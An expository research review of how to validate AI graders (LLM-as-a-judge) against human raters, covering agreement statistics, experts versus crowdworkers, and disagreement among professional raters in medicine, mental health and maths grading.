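$\text{MSE}(A,P)$ is the mean squared difference between the AI grader's scores and $P$. A perfect grader gets an agreement figure of 1, and one that gives every essay the average score gets 0.

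Nobody can observe $P$, but essays with two human scores can be used to estimate how much error to subtract. When two raters score the same essay, their scores differ only because of their errors, so half the mean squared difference estimates $\sigma^2$. The average of the two scores has half as much error variance, $\sigma^2/2$. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.4, the two-rater averages have a variance of 1.0, and the AI grader's mean squared difference from them is 0.36. The uncorrected agreement figure is 1 − 0.36/1.0 = 0.64. Subtracting the error variance of 0.2 from both the mean squared difference and the variance gives 1 − 0.16/0.8 = 0.80.

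In the simulation, the uncorrected figure for one AI grader ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the raters. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses with two scores each, though 500 may be enough if the raters correlate above 0.65. With too few such responses, PRMSE can exceed 1. Casabianca and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS point out that PRMSE has no standard pass mark.

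PRMSE assumes that raters are a random sample from a pool, with errors that average zero and do not depend on the essay. Individual raters can be inconsistent, but the pool must be right on average. In the amateur example, an AI grader that copied the raters' mixture of $T$ and $S$ would get a PRMSE of 1, while one that measured $T$ perfectly would get at most 0.50.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a test of whether an AI grader can replace human raters. The test needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all scored.

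1. Hold out one rater. For each item, check whether the AI grader or the held-out rater is closer to the remaining raters' scores. A tie counts as a win for both.
2. Test whether the AI grader's share of wins is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI grading.
3. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
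4. Accept the AI grader as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With enough items, an AI grader that won on 45% of them and lost on 55% could therefore replace an expert but not a crowdworker. The larger allowance for experts makes sense as a judgement about cost, since experts are expensive, but a reader could easily mistake "can replace experts" for "is as good as experts". On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, which are now old, passed with some form of instructions.

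They also prove that the ideal AI grader under this test reproduces the panel's average or, for categories, its majority vote. The test therefore rewards closeness to $P$, whatever $P$ measures. Suppose an AI grader scored only the irrelevant feature $S$, on a scale that suited the five amateurs in the example. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would be closer than the held-out amateur to the other four on about 58% of essays. Given enough essays, it would pass without measuring the construct at all, because it has no random error and the amateurs have a lot.

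To guard against weak raters, Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible, setting a smaller allowance when raters agree poorly, and describing the raters fully. They also offer two ways to account for competence in the test. Researchers can weight each rater by a quality score, for example from a qualification test, or check whether the AI grader or non-expert raters agree more closely with a trusted expert. Both methods require evidence of competence from outside the test.

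An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference between humans and an AI grader is smaller than a margin set in advance. An ordinary test may find no significant difference simply because the sample is small. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) bases the margin on how much agreement varies between two groups of humans. The procedure replaces one rater at a time with a language model and checks whether the group's Krippendorff's alpha stays within the margin.

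GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with and without it. It failed on the truthfulness of politicians' statements because the results varied too much to establish equivalence, although alpha rose only from 0.098 to 0.100. Replacing a rater with random answers lowered alpha from 0.199 to 0.164 for the films but only from 0.098 to 0.090 for the statements. The statements had 43 raters who already agreed very little, so replacing one had little effect.

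This test assumes that the human group is an acceptable standard, however poorly its members agree. That may be reasonable for films, where tastes differ, but it is less so for factual claims. An expert judge had already labelled each political statement for truthfulness, so comparing the model's ratings with those labels would have tested its accuracy more directly than checking whether its ratings resembled the group's.

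### When an AI grader learns the raters' errors

Rater error can also affect the AI grader if developers train it on human scores. Random error does relatively little harm here, because training on many essays averages much of it out. In earlier work on spoken English, Loukina and colleagues found that an AI grader trained on error-free scores did no better than one trained on noisier scores. Such a grader may be better than its agreement figure suggests, because random error in the human scores used for testing still lowers the figure.

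Errors that follow a pattern do not average out. Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used data from a large writing assessment to study the effects of training scores that are too severe or bunched near the middle of the scale. They found that an essay-scoring engine may reproduce these errors in its own scores. If the training raters score a point too low, for example, an engine trained to predict their scores will tend to score too low as well, because the training data contain no evidence of the error.

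Bunching is harder to correct than severity. An engine trained on the scores of the earlier example's rater, who gives only 3s and 4s, could learn to separate weak essays from strong ones, but it couldn't learn the difference between a 4 and a 6 from those scores. It could still match that rater exactly on every new essay.

A comparison with the same kind of raters will therefore miss these errors. For example, the Texas check on average scores would detect an engine that scored more severely than the raters, but not one that had learned their severity. Essays already scored by a separate expert panel could reveal the errors, provided the panel does not make them too. Wind and colleagues note that developers rarely examine the quality of the human ratings used to train these engines.

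## The same AI grader measured against experts and against amateurs

Real panels can differ in the same way as those in the previous section's invented example. Several studies have compared one AI grader with both experts and amateurs. The agreement figure often depended heavily on the panel, but the studies conflict on which group AI graders resemble more.

### Closer to the experts

SummEval is a public collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 summarising programs produced from the same 100 news articles. Fabbri and colleagues published it in 2021 with two sets of scores, one from three experts and one from five crowdworkers. Both groups scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, score the summaries too.

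Scores from the largest version of the model that Narayanan used had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the quality being graded, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. A developer who had only the crowdworkers' scores would have called this AI grader useless, even though it might have seemed fairly good when compared with the experts.

Across six versions of the model, from smallest to largest, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never passed 0.06, so the model's weakness doesn't explain the gap. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The reliability of the crowd's average was 0.83, similar to the experts'.

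Narayanan then tested whether each panel's scores distinguished the 16 programs, which is what a developer choosing between programs needs to know. The measure, eta squared, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups of summaries:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_{g} n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of summary $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the scores, $\bar{x}_g$ is the average for group $g$ and $n_g$ is the number of summaries in that group. The groups can be the programs or the articles. Suppose two programs each summarise two articles:

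| Summary | Experts' score | Crowd's score |
|---|---|---|
| Program A, article 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Program A, article 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Program B, article 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Program B, article 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of scores average 3, and in both the squared differences from 3 add up to 10. The experts' averages for the two programs are 4.5 and 1.5, so the numerator is 4 × 1.5², or 9, and eta squared is 0.9. The crowd's averages are 3.5 and 2.5, which gives 0.1. Grouping by article instead gives 0.1 for the experts and 0.9 for the crowd. In this example, the experts' scores depended mostly on the program and the crowd's mostly on the article.

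In SummEval, differences between the 16 summarization programs accounted for 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores and about 1% of the variation in the crowd's. Chance alone would produce about 1%, so the crowd's scores contained no detectable information about which programs wrote better summaries. Differences between the articles being summarized accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

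These figures leave most of the crowd's consistency unexplained. The crowdworkers agreed about individual summaries, but their scores had almost nothing to do with the program, the experts' opinions or even the summary's length. It is hard to think of a quality that fits this pattern, but a clerical error would. If the crowd's scores were matched to the wrong summaries of each article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, but their scores would lose any connection with the programs, the experts and the AI grader.

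Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published reliability figures, but such a mix-up would not change those figures. Fabbri and colleagues had also found a correlation near zero between the two panels, so any error would have to be in the original data. The mix-up is speculation, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on SummEval alone.

Narayanan points out other limits. The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one wording of the instructions. The experts also scored in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second, while the crowdworkers scored once, on their own. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.41 among the experts in the first round, slightly below the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The results therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the second round.

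Newer models show a similar pattern. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with expert and crowd scores on the same four qualities. Both models agreed much more with the experts than with the crowd on coherence, consistency and relevance. On consistency, Gemma 3 had an alpha of 0.65 with the experts, while the crowd's alpha with the experts was −0.35, worse than chance. On fluency, however, both models and the crowd agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

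Judgements of empathy show the same tendency. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four datasets, which together had 21 questions for raters, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The experts were three of the researchers: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and crowdworkers answered the same questions. Some of the crowdworkers' answers already existed, and the rest were newly collected.

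The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the AI grader and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its table of results supports 0.33.) In the same table, the AI grader's median agreement with the crowd was 0.30. The grader agreed more with the experts than with the crowd on 20 of the 21 questions, and fluency was again the exception.

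Kumar and colleagues compared the AI grader with the median of the three experts' scores, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. The grader's figure of 0.60 therefore doesn't show that it matched a human expert. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and the median like an average, the formulas in the previous section put a typical expert at about 0.65 against the other two combined, and the AI grader at about 0.57 against the same two.

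The AI grader also had help that many of the crowdworkers lacked, because its instructions for each dataset included three example conversations with expert scores. The crowdworkers' preparation ranged from an hour of practice with feedback to none that the original researchers described. Some of the AI grader's advantage may therefore come from the examples of how experts used the scale. But even the crowdworkers who practiced for an hour agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

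The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more or showing understanding.

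In one of the datasets, the people seeking support had rated how understood or cared for the reply made them feel. The crowd's scores were closer to these ratings than the experts' were on six of nine questions. Kumar and colleagues caution that this may simply be because both groups were generous.

### Closer to the amateurs

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found the opposite pattern with advice on diet and mental health. They wrote 25 questions or instructions in each field and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, respond to each. A third model, GPT-4, then chose the better response overall. Ten registered dietitians compared the same pairs of responses for diet, and ten clinical psychologists did so for mental health. Ten lay users recruited online also judged each set.

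GPT-4 agreed with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields, but with the dietitians only 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Choosing randomly between the two responses would have produced agreement about half the time. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, so disagreement among the experts doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 agreed with them less often.

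The evidence that GPT-4 agrees more with lay users than with dietitians is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. All of GPT-4's figures for overall preference are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25. In that case, GPT-4 matched the lay users on 20 of the diet questions and the dietitians on 16. Szymanski and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference, but comparing 20 with 16 out of 25 gives a p-value of about 0.2. Their test probably treated all 250 answers from each group as independent, although they came from the same ten people answering the same 25 questions.

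Across both fields, the AI grader matched the lay users on 40 of 50 questions and the experts on 31 of 50. The difference is just about significant by the usual standard, so it may well be real, but another 50 questions could easily produce a much smaller one.

Bavaresco and colleagues provide larger-scale but uncertain support for the finding. Across their datasets with graded scores, every model correlated more closely on average with non-experts than with experts, but the two groups had mostly judged different things. GPT-4o's correlations with non-experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, on tasks such as deciding whether a reply fits a conversation. Its correlations with experts ranged from 0.17 on one set of Chinese-to-English translations to 0.82 on solutions to school maths problems. Because the correlations varied so much between tasks, the difference in averages may have little to do with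 expertise.

In another of their datasets, experts and crowdworkers judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, using categories instead of graded scores. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd, so the most direct comparison in the collection shows no sign that GPT-4o was closer to the amateurs. Both figures are below zero because the models rarely labelled anything "safe", usually choosing "unsafe" or "unsure" instead.

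The table gives the results from the studies in which experts and amateurs judged the same material and the AI grader agreed with at least one group at a better than chance level.

| Study and index | AI grader with experts | AI grader with amateurs | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan, average correlation | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Kumar and colleagues, median weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
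| Szymanski and colleagues, same choice on diet | 64% | 80% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, same choice on mental health | 60% | 80% | 72% |

Narayanan's figure of 0.76 measures each expert's agreement with the average of the other two, so it is a fairer standard for the AI grader than agreement between individual experts. But it is inflated because the experts had seen one another's earlier scores.

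### Careless crowd work

If crowdworkers rush, their scores will contain more random error and any AI grader will agree with them less. This could partly explain why AI graders in some studies agree less with amateurs than with experts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, pairs of lay raters barely agreed with each other. Their agreement on three qualities was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect. Two AI graders reached weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with two clinically trained experts, though comparing the graders with the experts' average may have raised these figures.

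The SummEval crowdworkers agreed with one another, so carelessness doesn't explain the SummEval result. Fabbri and colleagues had also screened them and paid them an average of $12 an hour. The crowd's scores do show some halo effect, which careless scoring could produce. But Narayanan found that the crowd's overall scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.07, so the halo effect can't be the main cause.

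The diet and mental health results are even harder to explain this way. Lay users who clicked at random would have matched GPT-4 about half the time, but they matched it on 80% of the questions. GPT-4 and the lay users must have shared some standard, or at least responded to the same features of the answers.

### Training on lay preferences

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this common standard comes from how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. Most of them are not experts in diet or psychology, so the model may favour what lay people favour, both when it writes answers and when it grades them.

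After finding the gap with the experts, the team ran a follow-up study with lay users to test this idea. The result matched the prediction, which supports the idea. The team also told GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. This raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field and lowered its agreement with the lay users by the same amount. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but four points is one question out of 25.

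Preference training alone does not explain the results of the other studies. The AI graders in the SummEval and empathy studies were also tuned chat models, which developers commonly train on preferences, yet they agreed more with experts than with amateurs. None of these studies tested the effect of preference training directly by comparing a model before and after it on material that both experts and amateurs had judged.

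Bavaresco and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call speculative. Non-experts may rely on surface features, as language models do, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. The reasons GPT-4 gave for its choices on diet and mental health are consistent with this. It often treated a more detailed answer as clearer, whereas the experts wanted simple language and only as much detail as a client could use. One psychologist warned that a long list of symptoms might needlessly worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If lay users also liked the fuller answers, they could often agree with GPT-4 for that reason rather than because of preference training.

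### Rubrics and overall preferences

The grading tasks also differed between studies. In the SummEval and empathy studies, the AI grader scored named qualities using criteria for each, and in the empathy study it also had expert-scored examples. GPT-4 had to choose which piece of advice was better overall. An overall choice leaves each judge to decide what matters most, and a dietitian may reject an otherwise excellent answer for one dangerous sentence.

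In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six configurations of language models graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. With a rubric, the choice of AI grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. When the experimenters removed both the rubric and the official answer, scores rose and reliability collapsed. This shows that written standards make AI graders agree with one another, though not necessarily with experts.

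Szymanski and colleagues also asked which response was better on specific aspects, such as accuracy, clarity or personalisation. GPT-4's agreement with the experts on these questions ranged from 55 to 80%. Compared with its agreement on overall preference, the average was slightly lower in dietetics and somewhat higher in mental health. Each figure comes from only about ten comparisons, so differences between aspects could easily be due to chance. The questions named the aspects but did not give the experts' criteria, so they are a weak substitute for a rubric.

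Without a clear rubric, an AI grader may rely on the general preferences it learned in preference training, which are mostly those of lay people. Given a rubric and examples from experts, it may apply them more consistently than crowdworkers do. This explanation fits all the results in the table, but others might too, because the studies also differ in their tasks, models and indices.

### Missing knowledge and different standards

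An AI grader could also agree with amateurs because both miss the same errors. One dietitian objected that an answer didn't stress the dangers of a ketogenic (very low-carbohydrate) diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave someone a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. According to Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations often missed such problems.

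If missing knowledge is the main cause, stronger models should agree more with experts, and they often do. Narayanan's larger models came much closer to the experts than the smaller ones did. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI graders scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. Stronger models agreed more with the experts, with correlations rising from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Both the experts and the AI graders had the most difficulty agreeing on whether an idea was sound.

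*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring both the AI grader and human experts against individual experts. GPT-5.5 and the experts chose the better of two AI-written research reports. The model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and the plausible range for the model's figure is 54 to 80%, so the model may be no better than a typical expert. Still, results like these suggest that GPT-4's 60 to 64% is a poor guide to how well current models would do on diet and mental health.

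In the summary experiment with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, the researchers also trained probes, simple programs that predict a score from a model's internal activity. The models' own fluency scores agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict, but the probes reached alphas of 0.42 to 0.60 for fluency. The models therefore contained useful information about fluency that their scores did not reflect.

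*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as exam markers on 224 answers that high school students had written to 14 maths problems. Each model had the problem, a reference solution and a rubric that gave points for each step. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of expert graders.

| AI grader | Same score as the expert | Off by two points or more |
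|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 49% |

A second human grader marked 50 of the answers without seeing the original scores. The two humans gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. The rubric was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently, and the poor agreement came mainly from the AI graders.

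Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. The largest group, 26 answers, involved disagreement about how serious an error was. In one, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini labeled the mistake major but gave 11 points out of 14, crediting the later steps because they followed logically from the wrong expression. The expert gave 2. In another case, Gemini gave full marks to an answer with missing steps, on the grounds that the correct result implied them. The expert gave 9 out of 14 because the rubric required the student to show the work.

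Gemini had enough mathematical knowledge to notice the first student's mistake, but it applied a different standard for partial credit from the experts, even with the rubric in its instructions. Asking it to verify its work first did not help, and neither did giving it two graded answers to the same problem as examples. A rubric therefore does not guarantee that an AI grader will score as experts do, at least when the rubric leaves room for judgement about later steps.

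The same models did better on answers other language models had written to the same problems. Gemini matched the experts on 68% of those answers, compared with 38% of the students'. Mao and colleagues found that the students' errors were more varied and harder for a language model to predict, which may be why the AI graders graded them less well. A developer who tests an AI grader only on AI-written answers could therefore overestimate how well it will grade students' work.

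### Leniency in newer AI graders

Other studies of technical work have also found AI graders more generous than experts. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares AI and expert scores for university-level mathematical proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts averaged 0.795. GPT-5.2 Pro came closest at 0.830, followed by Gemini 3.0 Pro at 0.855, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.901. These averages show that the AI graders were more lenient, but they are weak evidence of how well the graders ranked the proofs.

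*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) found that the AI grader's total scores on physics olympiad papers agreed closely with the official ones. In one exam, it picked out the same top five students as the examiners, though in a different order. But it gave partial credit more readily for incomplete or plausible-looking work, especially in diagrams, graphs and conceptual explanations. More than one examiner had checked the official scores, so they were probably a better benchmark than a single examiner's first marks.

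This generosity resembles that of the crowdworkers who judged empathy, and it would fit the idea that models learn lay standards from preference training. But none of these maths and physics comparisons included amateur markers, and trained amateurs with a strict mark scheme might have scored as severely as the experts. The leniency could also come from the AI graders' tendency to fill gaps in a student's reasoning, as Gemini did when it inferred the missing steps.

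Not all newer models are lenient, either. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores on four handwritten maths exams differed very little on average from the human graders' scores. Some of the remaining disagreement arose because the human graders had clicked on the wrong score or marked inconsistently from one occasion to another.

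## When experts disagree and when lay judgement is the right standard

Comparing an AI grader with experts can show how good it is only if the experts broadly agree about what good work looks like. Professionals rating AI-written health advice or office work often disagree. A better rating procedure would remove some of this disagreement, but some comes from different views of what a good answer is. For some qualities, such as whether patients can follow a leaflet, experts may be the wrong people to ask.

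### How far professionals agree about AI output

For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice from chatbots, physicians judged whether answers met written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians' agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is only about 0.36.

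Consistent differences in how lenient physicians are account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, whereas the rate of split verdicts implies that disagreement within cases accounts for about 60%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to individual cases and discuss it mainly as disagreement. However, their model has no term for answer quality, so that figure also includes real differences in quality that both physicians noticed.

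*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI-written health summaries, partly because the model agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another on 3,000 HealthBench examples. The macro-F1 scores, which give met and unmet criteria equal weight, were 0.707 and 0.681. An AI grader can match physicians who agree at this level without being very accurate.

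Agreement also depends on which AI system wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), groups of 90 and 45 physicians graded the same answers to medical questions in Chinese. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 on 5 to 7% of cases for the three models whose answers produced the most agreement, compared with more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Professionals in other fields disagree too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, people in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by AI systems and by a human professional. These raters agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. When other experts re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

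Carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of this disagreement, because graders spent an average of over an hour on each comparison and justified their choices in writing. They often considered style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two competent professionals who weigh these differently could choose different winners.

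Raters seem to agree more when the overall choice is split into narrow questions. In *MKA* (2026), another test of AI systems on professional tasks, three raters from the relevant field gave the same verdict on 99.7% of the pass/fail criteria. Its tasks differed from GDPval's, so the format may not explain the whole difference in agreement. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found a similar contrast when different actors played the same patient. Rankings of the doctors and AI systems were fairly consistent between actors on case-specific items, but not on broad qualities such as explaining information clearly. Some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences in performance, since the conversations also differed.

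In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts who had not practiced scoring together rated 74 "skills", packages that equip AI agents for medical research tasks. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average, and the reliability of a single expert's scores was 0.30. The paper suggests that an AI grader whose scores differ from the experts' by about as much could be a credible substitute for a first check, but this standard becomes easier to meet the more the experts disagree.

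### Psychiatrists and chatbot safety

The most detailed evidence of expert disagreement comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with a description of every level. They had practised together for 90 minutes and did not know which model wrote each reply.

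Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. For a single psychiatrist, the coefficient ranged from 0.09 on boundaries (whether the chatbot was clear about its limits) to 0.30 on active listening. It was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to 0.22–0.56.

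The experts disagreed more about some of the most dangerous situations. Their scores for replies about suicide differed from their average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. They disagreed as much about replies on hallucinations as about those on suicide.

The psychiatrists' average scores on the two harm scales ranged from 3.9 to 4.8, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. Most replies were therefore near the safe end, which leaves little variation between replies and lowers the intraclass correlation even when raters' scores are close. The low correlations don't mean that the psychiatrists often mistook dangerous replies for safe ones.

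The disagreement over boundaries was large and systematic. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while psychiatrist A averaged 3.8. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a high score required the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

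Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two raters hold incompatible but defensible views of what a chatbot should do. The rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. Its description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and then mentions overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral where needed. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C may have followed the words about disclaimers more literally than A did.

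C gave the lowest empathy scores of the three raters but the highest scores on the harm scales, where a higher score means a safer reply. Jafari and colleagues interpret those high scores as greater concern about harm, which contradicts their own rubric. Because C was strict on some scales and lenient on others, no single correction for severity would bring C's scores into line with A's.

A much larger study can't show whether such disagreement is typical, because it doesn't report how well its experts agreed with one another. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) introduced MentalAlign-70k, a set of 70,000 ratings by three experts with psychiatric training. The ratings cover ten replies to each of 1,000 messages, on seven qualities.

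Badawi and colleagues report how consistently four AI graders ranked nine models compared with the experts. For safety, the figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, and the researchers suggest that AI graders may lack the expertise that safety requires. But the experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, so small errors could easily change the ranking. Without knowing how well the experts agreed with one another, nobody can tell how much of the inconsistency came from the AI graders.

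### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

Raters may disagree because one of them was careless, the rubric was vague, or they hold different settled professional views. These causes call for different remedies, and researchers can tell them apart using repeat ratings and written reasons, but not from a single agreement figure.

| Source | The same rater scores the piece again | Raters get a clearer rubric | Written reasons |
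|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The score often changes | Disagreement mostly remains | Missing, or at odds with the piece |
| Vague rubric | The score may stay the same | Disagreement falls | Raters define the same term differently |
| Settled difference | The score stays the same | Disagreement remains | Raters see the same features but value them differently |

Repeat ratings can also measure how much disagreement is settled. Suppose rater $j$ scores reply $i$ on occasion $t$:

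$$X_{ijt} = P_i + d_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

$P_i$ is again the pool's average score for the reply, $d_{ij}$ is this rater's lasting departure from it, and $e_{ijt}$ is the error in this particular rating. When one rater scores the same replies twice, only $e$ changes, so half the mean squared difference estimates its variance. The same calculation for two different raters estimates the combined variance of $d$ and $e$. If the estimates are 0.2 for repeat ratings and 0.8 for different raters, then 0.6 of the 0.8, or three-quarters, comes from lasting differences between raters. This works only if enough time passes for raters to forget their earlier scores.

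Neither HealthBench nor Jafari and colleagues collected repeat ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, agreement between pathologists on such cases was 48%, so much of their disagreement may come from individual pathologists' inconsistency rather than lasting differences of opinion.

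Rating speed can also point to carelessness. Badawi and colleagues report that reviewing a conversation with its ten replies took 5 to 10 minutes. Each reply received seven scores, so raters spent about four to nine seconds per score, including reading time. Experts working at that speed may be recording a general impression.

HealthBench provides evidence that graders disagree more when information is missing. Physicians had separately classified many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Where the wording was ambiguous or context was missing, the graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases. Where the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but if the patient's age or history is missing, each may imagine a different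 patient. Still, this classification explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tried to remove vagueness before the rating began. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes/no questions about replies to people with psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. They tested the questions on three practice cases and refined any with poor agreement between raters. Two raters then answered all seven questions about 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80. These two were probably not clinicians, since Reese and colleagues list using domain experts as raters among their plans.

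Psychiatrists can also agree on a narrow question. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read notes on 1,048 cases and agreed 90.4% of the time on whether there was enough information for a diagnosis.

But clear questions can hide a professional disagreement instead of resolving it. Reese and colleagues count any actionable advice to a person with psychosis as a risk, because nobody has shown that chatbots can advise such people safely. Jafari and colleagues used a rubric that gives a tailored step-by-step plan the highest score for actionability. Raters could apply either rule consistently, but the people who write the rules would still disagree.

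Written reasons are therefore the best evidence of a settled difference. C's explanation shows that C had noticed the referrals and thought they were not enough. It is better to collect reasons with the scores, because reasons given weeks later may be rationalisations. A useful next step would be to split the boundaries scale into two questions, whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it needs to. A and C would probably agree on the first, and any disagreement on the second would be about values.

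The reasons experts give can also show that they are rating outside their field. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients, and a gastroenterologist rated the two versions as comparable in 22 of 41 scenarios, most of them outside gastroenterology. Agreement among the three rose sharply on the other 19, so the apparent disagreement came largely from one physician declining to guess.

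### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experts who agree with each other, or who are confident, can still be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled decisions by people such as firefighters, agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must have regular patterns, so that what the expert can see reliably predicts what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

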